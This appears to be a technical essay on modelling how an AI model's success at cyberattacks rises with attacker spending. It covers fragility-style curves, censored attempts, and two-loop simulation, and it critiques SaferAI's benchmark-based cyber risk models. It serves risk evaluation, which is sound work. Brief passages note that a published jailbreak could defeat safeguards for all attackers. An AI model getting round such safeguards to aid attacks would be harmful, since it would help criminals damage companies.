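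Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed a curve of this kind in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). Engineers describe a machine's reliability by the chance that it fails within a given time. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They defined F(e) as the probability that a breach takes no more than effort e. They kept this function separate from the amount of effort attackers spend in a month or a year, which is hard to find out and depends heavily on the system's surroundings.

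### Units of effort

Attempts are easy to count, but one attempt may use two million tokens and another 100 million. Tokens measure the model's work but not paid tools or human labour. Expert hours matter when a person guides the model or builds its scaffold, although an hour from one expert may be worth ten from another.

Money puts all of these on one scale, and many attackers run short of it. *Beyond Success Rate* plots success against both tokens and dollars. On its defensive benchmark, the dollar figures include paid web searches and domain ownership look-ups, which a token count would miss. The choice of unit can also change which model looks best. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, gave agents between $1 and $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly on small budgets because its tokens were expensive, but could achieve the best results with a large enough budget.

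Measuring effort in money has the drawback that prices change. If a model costs $1 per million tokens, an attacker with $2.50 can buy 2.5 million tokens. If the price falls to ten cents, he can buy 25 million, and his chance of success rises although neither he nor the model has improved. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of a 73-fold yearly fall in cost includes gains from switching to newer models, so the curve for a single model may shift more slowly. It is safer to fit the curve in tokens and convert it to money using the price on a stated date.

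The conversion also has to separate fixed costs from the cost of each attempt. If a scaffold costs $5,000 to build and each attempt costs $10, an attacker with $6,000 can make 100 attempts, not the 600 that dividing the whole budget by $10 would give.

### Curves from toxicology and earthquake engineering

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a substance and plot the share of each group that responds. They summarise this *dose-response curve* by the dose at which half the animals respond and by how steeply the curve rises. A shallow curve means the animals differ widely in tolerance. Similarly, an effort-response curve is shallow if some attempts succeed after 2 million tokens and others need 50 million. A dose-response curve levels off below 100% if some animals would not respond to any dose, and an effort-response curve does the same if the model sometimes makes a mistake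 it can't recover from.

Nuclear engineers use a *fragility curve*, which gives the probability that a component fails at a given strength of shaking. Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues (1980) estimated such curves for the Oyster Creek plant in *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant*. They treated the shaking that a component can withstand as a best estimate multiplied by two random factors. One factor represents randomness that more data could not reduce. For example, two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a building differently. The other factor represents ignorance, such as errors from approximate calculations.

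Each factor has a median of 1 and follows a *lognormal* distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. Kennedy and colleagues called the spread of the first factor βR and the spread of the second βU. They preferred this to a single failure probability because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain it is.

### The fragility form applied to an attack

To adapt the fragility curve, a modeller can replace the strength of the shaking with the attacker's effort, and the component's failure with a successful attack:

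P(success at effort E) = c × Φ(ln(E / E50) / βR)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The *ceiling*, c, is the success rate that one attempt would approach with unlimited effort. E50 is the effort at which the success rate reaches half the ceiling. βR is the spread between attempts, and βU is the spread that represents the modeller's uncertainty about E50.

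The formula is an illustration, and real attacks may follow a different curve. Near its middle, the formula matches one rough finding, that success on AISI's cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget.

Suppose c is 1, the modeller's central estimate of E50 is 10 million tokens, βR is 1.5 and βU is 1.0. If E50 is exactly 10 million, about two-thirds of attempts need between 2.2 and 45 million tokens to succeed. The modeller is also uncertain about E50, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 52 million tokens. The table shows the results for single attempts of different lengths.

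| Tokens spent on one attempt | Success rate if E50 is 10 million | 5–95% band from ignorance about E50 | Average over that ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 18% | 2% to 57% | 22% |
| 10 million | 50% | 14% to 86% | 50% |
| 50 million | 86% | 49% to 98% | 81% |

The last column combines the two spreads into one of √(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.8. This gives the right probability for a single attack, but it doesn't show that further testing could move the 22% to anywhere from about 2% to 57%.

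The chance of success also depends on how the attacker divides his effort. With E50 at 10 million tokens, one attempt of 50 million tokens succeeds 86% of the time, while five independent attempts of 10 million tokens each would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

Nuclear engineers often want one cautious number from a fragility curve. A document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a measure called HCLPF (high confidence of low probability of failure), a level of shaking at which engineers have 95% confidence that the chance of failure is no more than 5%. The equivalent for an attack is the effort at which the modeller is 95% confident that the success rate is at most 5%:

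E50 × exp(−1.645 × (βR + βU)) = 10 million × exp(−4.11) ≈ 164,000 tokens

This is about a sixtieth of E50, and it depends on the lower end of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. The formula never gives exactly zero, but a model that has to read a million tokens of source code before starting can't succeed with 164,000.

### Attempts that run out of budget

When an attempt reaches its token limit without success, the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more tokens. Statisticians call this observation *censored*. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) tried to predict an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent would need for each task when some runs stop early to save money. Their bounds were too high when they counted every stopped run as exceeding the prediction, and too low when they ignored the stopped runs.

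These errors can be large. Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens and five with a limit of 50 million. With the lower limit, one attempt succeeds after 4 million tokens and the other four reach the limit. With the higher limit, three attempts succeed, after 6, 20 and 30 million tokens, and the other two reach the limit. Her success rate is 40% if she counts the attempts that reached the limit as failures, and 100% if she drops them.

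The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, avoids both errors. At each success, it considers only the attempts that are still running:

| Tokens used | Attempts still running | Share that have not succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 10 | 90% |
| 6 million | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 20 million | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 million | 3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

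The estimated success rate within 50 million tokens is therefore 60%. The four short attempts that ran out of tokens provide evidence only up to 10 million tokens.

This method assumes that the reason for stopping an attempt is unrelated to how close it was to succeeding. If the evaluator stops attempts that look hopeless and treats them as censored, her estimate will be too high. Maor Lotan and colleagues satisfy the assumption by choosing at random which stopped runs to continue, then giving those runs extra weight. If an evaluator continues one stopped run in four, each continued run counts four times. She can then estimate the success rate at large budgets without finishing every run.

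Reaching a limit doesn't mean an attempt was about to succeed, either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed tasks and the other in 19%. In simulations of different token limits, the first model gained almost nothing from a much higher limit.

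The evaluator therefore needs to record why each attempt ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests with feedback, models ran out of tokens in about 39% of failures on TerminalBench and about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other failures ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, which is evidence of a ceiling under that scaffold. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, similarly treats runs that reach the time limit as censored, because the robot was still working, and separately records runs that could never succeed.

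### Variation between attempts and between tasks

An evaluator who makes one attempt at each of many tasks can fit a curve but can't tell how much of its spread comes from chance and how much from differences between tasks. A fitted spread of 2.5 could come entirely from chance between attempts at the same task. It could also combine a spread of 1.5 between attempts at the same task with a spread of 2.0 in the tasks' E50 values, since √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5.

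A second attempt at each task distinguishes the two cases. At the effort level where half of all attempts succeed, two attempts at the same task have the same result 50% of the time if only chance matters, and 72% of the time in the mixed case. An attacker who makes two attempts at one target has a 75% chance of at least one success if only chance matters, and a 64% chance in the mixed case.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines the same problem in METR's time-horizon data. Several analysts had concluded from curves fitted to these data that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the curves can't support this conclusion. Suppose that on half of the tasks an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work, and on the rest it never fails. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The failure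 rate seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to about 17% in the second, although it is constant on every task. This happens because the runs that survive the first hour are more likely to be on tasks the agent never fails.

Zhao used repeated runs to compare how often one run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. The results gave no evidence that failure becomes less likely within a task. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results suggested that failure becomes more likely, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

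In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Differences between tasks would produce such agreement, but so would a shared technical fault in runs launched together. They therefore also compared runs from separate batches.

A modeller may start from the time a human would need when predicting E50 for an untested target. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this time does not predict difficulty equally well across its range. They fitted a statistical model to 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their model also gives each task its own difficulty,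 so two tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty for the AI.

### A ceiling that the data do not reach

An evaluator can't estimate the ceiling from a curve that is still rising. The two hypothetical curves below are almost the same up to five million tokens. The first has a ceiling of 100%, an E50 of 10 million and a βR of 1.5. The second has a ceiling of 50%, an E50 of 3.4 million and a βR of 1.05.

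| Tokens | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6% | 6% |
| 2.5 million | 18% | 19% |
| 5 million | 32% | 32% |
| 10 million | 50% | 42% |
| 50 million | 86% | 50% |

If the tests stopped at five million tokens, an evaluator could not tell these curves apart with a few hundred attempts at each budget. The evaluator should then report the measured part of the curve and a range for the ceiling. Fitting the formula will still produce a single best value for c, but that value will depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

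Even if we know the ceiling is 50%, we don't know whether the model makes a fatal early mistake in half of all attempts, in which case starting again will help, or can't do half of the tasks at all.

### Which ingredients are chance and which are ignorance

Kennedy and colleagues include material properties in both of their spreads. Steel strength varies randomly from piece to piece, and engineers are also ignorant of the exact properties of the steel in a given plant. The components of an effort-response curve can also be treated as randomness or ignorance, depending on the question.

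| Ingredient | One known target and attacker | Many targets and attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Luck during an attempt | Chance | Chance |
| Difficulty of the target | Ignorance | Variation between targets |
| Skill of the attacker | Ignorance | Variation between attackers |
| Whether the model can do the task at all | Ignorance | Variation between targets |
| A better scaffold that nobody has found yet | Ignorance | Ignorance, shared by every attacker |
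| Error from testing too few attempts | Ignorance | Ignorance, shared by every attacker |

For example, suppose that networks' E50 values have a median of 10 million tokens and a spread of 2.0, and that attempts at any one network have a spread of 1.5. A bank wants to know how likely one attempt of 2.5 million tokens is to succeed against its own network, which nobody has tested. The network has a definite E50 that the modeller doesn't know, so the spread of 2.0 belongs in βU. The modeller's average estimate is 29%, but the 5–95% band for the bank's true success rate runs from 0.1% to 90%. A few tests on a copy of the network would narrow that band considerably.

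An insurer asks about 1,000 networks drawn from the same population, with one attempt at each. The spread of 2.0 now describes variation between networks, and the easy and hard ones largely balance out. If the modeller has the right median and spreads, she can predict with some confidence that about 290 attacks will succeed. Tests on one of the networks would hardly change that prediction. She may still be wrong about the median, and that mistake would affect her predictions for all 1,000 networks.

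Ignorance also depends on who makes the estimate. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a system's owner and its attacker lack different information, so they can reasonably give different probabilities for the same breach. The owner may know that one server is missing a security update, while the attacker knows which methods he plans to use.

### Objections to the curve

Effort combines several quantities. Littlewood and colleagues described it as an indirect measure of cost, elapsed time, experience and ability, among other things, and *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* adds education, computer time and hours of labour. Two attackers who each spend $1,000 may get very different results if one buys tokens and the other hires an expert for a day. A modeller can use a separate curve for each type of attacker, such as an amateur with a public scaffold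 or a professional team with its own scaffold, but then needs test results, or at least expert estimates, for each type.

A curve fitted to independent attempts will also be wrong for attackers who learn. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who tries passwords at random but never repeats one. With 1,000 possible passwords, she is certain to succeed within 1,000 guesses, but she would have only a 63% chance if she forgot her earlier guesses. In *CyberGym-E2E*, agents that had failed a task usually failed again when they started over, because they tended to repeat similar mistakes. Giving them a summary of the failed attempt and targeted feedback raised success on those tasks by 5 to 7 percentage points.

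To measure a curve for an attacker who learns, evaluators have to let the model carry its notes from one attempt to the next and count the effort of the whole campaign. But Littlewood and colleagues observe that attackers also invent methods nobody had considered. No test can include those methods, so the modeller has to allow for them with a wider βU.

The curve is least reliable when extrapolated beyond the tested range. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the form of the relationship between accuracy and inference compute depends on how the compute is used. In some games, for instance, playing strength eventually stops rising. Modellers who must extrapolate should therefore fit several curve shapes and report how much the predictions differ.

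A few attempts with a large token budget can be more informative than many with a small one. Even thousands of attempts at five million tokens would not distinguish the two hypothetical curves with different ceilings, because both give a 32% success rate at that budget. Twenty attempts at 50 million tokens would produce about 17 successes on average if the ceiling is 100% and ten if it is 50%, and would cost at most $1,000 at $1 per million tokens.

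## Using the curve in a risk model

A risk model for AI misuse usually estimates a year's harm by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = potential attackers × chance that each one tries × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 10,000 people could use an AI model to take over company networks, a tenth of them try each year, 3% of those succeed, and each success costs its victim $1 million. The expected harm is then $30 million a year. The AI model's capability mainly affects the chance of success, but if it makes attacks easier, more people may also try, and those who succeed may do more damage.

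A test at a single budget can't supply the 3%, because attackers spend very different amounts.

### A thousand attackers with different budgets

Suppose that, on the effort-response curve, an attacker who spends $10 in a year has a 2% chance of success, rising to 10% at $100, 30% at $1,000, 45% at $10,000 and 50% at $100,000. Each rate includes any retries the money pays for. Of the 1,000 people who try each year, 900 spend $10, 90 spend $100, nine spend $1,000 and one spends $10,000. The modeller multiplies the number of attackers at each budget by the success rate at that budget, then adds the results.

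| Budget | Attackers | Success rate | Expected successes | Success rate if prices fall tenfold | Expected successes if prices fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 900 | 2% | 18 | 10% | 90 |
| $100 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 30% | 27 |
| $1,000 | 9 | 30% | 2.7 | 45% | 4.1 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 45% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 30 | | about 122 |

At current prices, the curve gives about 30 successes a year, or 3% of the attackers. A modeller who receives a simpler description of the same capability can get a very different total:

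| What the modeller hears | Success rate she uses for everyone | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is absent | 0% | 0 |
| The score from a $10 test | 2% | 20 |
| The score from a $10,000 test | 45% | 450 |
| The capability is present | 100% | 1,000 |

The $10 score comes closest because nine-tenths of the attackers spend $10, but it still misses a third of the successes. The error is much larger if attackers with more money target bigger companies. Suppose a successful $10 attack does $100,000 of damage, and damage rises in proportion to spending. The curve then gives an expected damage of about $83 million a year, more than half of it from the single attacker with $10,000. Using the $10 score for every attacker gives about $7 million.

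If the price of tokens falls tenfold and attackers spend as much as before, each gets the success rate that used to cost ten times as much. The expected number of successes rises to about 122, although the AI model and any yes-or-no verdict about it are unchanged. This estimate may be too low, because more people may attack when their chances improve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out this effect in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but their method leaves it out. If the number of attackers at each budget also doubled, the expected number of successes would be about 243.

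### Errors that affect every attacker

Even if the modeller knew the curve exactly, the number of successes would vary from year to year by chance. For n independent attackers with success rate p, the variance is n × p × (1 − p). Adding this over the four budgets gives about 28, so the standard deviation is about 5. About 95% of years would have between 20 and 41 successes.

But she doesn't know the curve exactly. Suppose her evidence makes it equally likely that every success rate is half what the curve shows or one and a half times what it shows. The expected number of successes is about 15 in the first case and 45 in the second. The overall mean is still 30, but her uncertainty about the curve contributes a standard deviation of about 15, three times as much as chance does.

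A *two-loop simulation*, also called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo, keeps these two kinds of uncertainty apart:

1. In the outer loop, the program picks one of the possible curves at random.
2. In the inner loop, it keeps that curve fixed and simulates many years. For each year it draws a success or a failure for every attacker, using the rate for his budget, and counts the successes.
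3. It then returns to the outer loop and picks again.

Years simulated with the same curve vary by chance, but the average also differs from curve to curve, and the modeller doesn't know which curve is right. With the lower curve, most years have between 8 and 23 successes, and with the higher curve, most have between 33 and 58. The mean of 30 is a poor forecast because only about 4% of the simulated years have between 25 and 35 successes. If the modeller knew that the original curve was right, about 70% would.

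*Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes*, a 2017 paper describing the method, notes that the results can help a decision-maker judge whether learning more is worthwhile. In this example it probably is, because more tests could reduce the larger of the two standard deviations.

The program has to use the same curve for all 1,000 attackers in a simulated year. If it picked a new curve for each attacker, about half would get the lower rates and half the higher ones, so the errors would almost cancel out. The standard deviation of the yearly number of successes would then be about 5 instead of about 16, and the simulation would put the chance of more than 50 successes below 1 in 1,000 instead of at about 10%.

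Having more attackers reduces only the uncertainty from chance, relative to the mean. With 10,000 attackers, the expected number of successes is about 300, and the standard deviation from chance falls from 18% of the mean to 6%. The standard deviation from ignorance is still half the mean, because all the attackers use the same AI model and an error in its curve affects them all.

Researchers who estimate radiation doses face a similar problem. *Bayesian dose-response analysis for epidemiological studies with complex uncertainty in dose estimation* (2014) describes a two-loop simulation that produced 5,000 alternative sets of doses for 2,376 people. The simulation separates errors that affect many people, such as a wrong estimate of the fallout over a region, from errors that affect only one person.

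For AI, weak elicitation is one likely source of shared error. Murray and colleagues expect that its probability would influence their models' results more than any other quantity if they included it, because weak elicitation would make the models underestimate the risk in every scenario.

### Safeguards, defenders and other tools

The modeller also has to account for safeguards and defenders, which the tests behind the curve usually leave out. Safeguards may work better against some attackers than others. Suppose they stop 90% of the attackers with $10, half of those with $100 and a fifth of those with $1,000, but don't stop the one with $10,000. The expected number of successes falls from 30 to about 9. Applying the average share of attackers stopped, about 86%, to everyone would give only about 4. That estimate is too low because the safeguards mostly stop attackers who would probably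 have failed anyway. Safeguards can also fail against all attackers at once. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, the expected number could return to 30 within days.

Detection changes the shape of the curve as well as its height, because once defenders shut an attacker out, he can't spend the rest of his money on the same target. Suppose defenders always shut an attacker out by the time he has spent $100, so that nobody has more than a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes falls only from 30 to 28. But if damage rises with the attacker's budget as in the earlier example, the expected damage falls from $83 million to about $30 million.

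Some of the attackers would have succeeded without the AI model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends measuring how much risk a model adds to what an attacker could do with the money, skills and tools he already has. For most attackers, those tools now include other AI models.

Suppose that with their existing tools, the attackers would succeed 0.5%, 4%, 25% and 45% of the time at the four budgets, from lowest to highest. They would then have about 11 successes a year, so the new model adds about 19. Nearly all of the added successes come from attackers with $10 or $100. The attacker with $10,000 gains nothing, perhaps because he could already hire an expert. For other kinds of harm, even unlimited spending on AI may not be enough. CSIS gives the example of uranium enrichment, which a model may be able to explain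 although it can't supply the centrifuges.

The curve may also cover only part of an attack. If the test starts inside the network, multiplying its average success rate by the average chance of getting in can give the wrong chance of the whole attack succeeding. Suppose getting in and taking over each work 90% of the time at the half of companies with weak security, and 10% of the time at the other half. Both steps then average 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct figure is 41%, because attackers who get in are mostly inside weakly defended companies.

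Dependence of this kind has misled engineers too. According to *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), the Fukushima nuclear plant's backup generators stood close together, so when the site flooded, they no longer provided the redundancy the designers had planned.

### How SaferAI's models take capability in

SaferAI, the organisation that graded companies' safety frameworks, has used benchmark scores to estimate the risk from cyberattacks. It began with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The study covered a single step of an attack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware inside a large company. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They showed the experts five hacking challenges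 from the Cybench benchmark, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 and 330 minutes. For each challenge, the experts estimated how often the group would succeed with an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder.

The experts' estimates implied a success rate of 30% to 35% with the leading models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. These figures come from only five people. Seven experts finished the exercise, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

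The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. On the fourth challenge, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The first group thought a model that capable would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The second thought that hacking challenges were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, and that few criminals would know how to build a good scaffold, so the disagreement was partly about elicitation. Experts also asked whether "solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering with different assumptions.

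SaferAI's later method defines "solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances for up to 14 steps. The chance for each step is the chance of success given that the attacker completed the previous one, which allows for some dependence between steps.

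These risk models represent an AI model's capability by the hardest task it can solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Estimators judged how each of the four quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and all the easier ones. Nine human experts did this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts.

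The benchmark results that SaferAI used don't match its definition of "solve". The best BountyBench result it had, for OpenAI's o3 model, counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Murray and colleagues say this slightly overstates what the model could do, but the difference could be large, because a model that succeeds in only 21% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

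The researchers also had to turn a list of solved tasks into a single hardest task. They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and o3 had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated task 14 as the hardest that o3 could solve. The estimators therefore had to imagine a model that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although o3 had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

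The Cybench input depended on how reliably a model had to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved almost all of the easy tasks and about half of the medium ones. If the researchers counted only the easy tasks, the hardest selected task it could solve had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes. If they also counted half of the medium tasks, the hardest had taken 43 minutes. They used the 43-minute task for the scenarios that Claude estimated.

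It is therefore unclear what level of effort the benchmark score represents. Murray and colleagues carefully describe the attackers' resources: up to $1,000 for an amateur, about $10,000 for a small group and up to $1 million for a criminal syndicate. But they use the same benchmark task to represent the AI model's capability for every attacker, although a syndicate could afford far more attempts and a better scaffold. The estimators had to adjust for this using their own judgment. They may have done so well, but nobody can check the size of the adjustment or update it when prices fall.

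SaferAI could address this by running the benchmark at several budgets and using a separate score for each type of attacker. These budgets would have to be smaller than an attacker's total budget, because attackers also have to pay for people and equipment. CSIS similarly recommends that evaluators compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model.

With the best AI models of the time, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think it fell because Claude judged that current AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers more than help them, and because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated, the experts predicted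 a much larger increase in risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Murray and colleagues calculated the results with a single loop that represents only ignorance. In each round, the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about several quantities raises them all in the same round. They mention a two-loop version as a possible extension but left it out to keep the method simple.

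In the example with 1,000 attackers, a single loop of this kind would produce either 15 or 45 successes. It would leave out only chance, which is the smaller source of uncertainty there. Leaving out chance matters more for rare disasters. Suppose an attack that does $10 billion of damage succeeds once in ten years on average. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but about nine years in ten would have no damage, and nearly all the others would have $10 billion.

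SaferAI's models also leave out safeguards, because reports suggested that determined attackers could still get around them, and leave out how defenders might respond. The estimates may therefore be too high for attackers who can't get past the safeguards, or for companies that improve their defences.

### When a simpler input is enough

Adding a curve to such a model could make it even harder to get estimates from experts. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Adding five levels of effort would raise that to 250. Murray and colleagues warn that dividing a question into smaller parts can make the answer less accurate. Experts may have different attacks in mind when they estimate each part, so the combined result may not describe any plausible attack.

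Some researchers therefore prefer broad categories. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that sorts risks into bands, each covering about an order of magnitude. Its formula multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. The method is quick and avoids false precision, but the first probability depends on how much effort is allowed. In the example with 1,000 attackers, most people would say the model lacks the capability at $10 and has it at $10,000.

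A modeller with good records of real attacks may not need a curve. If the records show that 3% of attackers succeed, that figure already reflects their budgets, skills and opponents, which an artificial test may represent badly. If little changes, the figure will probably be the best guide to next year. But it doesn't indicate what will happen if prices fall tenfold, and no such records exist for an unreleased AI model.

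When she does need a curve, a few points may be enough. The table shows the results if she measures the success rate at only some budgets and estimates the rest by assuming that the rate rises by the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. She assumes the rate stays the same above the highest budget in the three-point curve.

| Points measured | Expected successes now | Expected successes if prices fall tenfold |
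|---|---|---|
| $10 and $1,000 | 36 | 176 |
| $10, $100 and $10,000 | 30 | 119 |
| All five budgets | 30 | 122 |

The three-point curve works almost as well as the full one. The two-point curve gives a reasonable answer at current prices but a poor one after the price fall, because it estimates a 16% success rate at $100 when the true rate is 10%, and after the fall that error affects the 900 attackers with the smallest budgets.

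She should therefore measure success at the budgets of the attackers likely to do the most harm, and also at ten times those budgets if she expects prices to fall. A single success rate is enough if all the attackers spend similar amounts, or if the curve is almost flat across their budgets. For example, if they all spend between $10,000 and $100,000, she could use 47% for everyone and be off by at most three percentage points.

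More points on the curve also help little if another part of the risk model is much less certain. If she can't tell whether 300 or 3,000 people will attack each year, the expected number of successes could be anywhere from 9 to 90, even if she knows the curve perfectly. The two-point curve would be off by less than a fifth at current prices, so she would do better to find out how many attackers there are.
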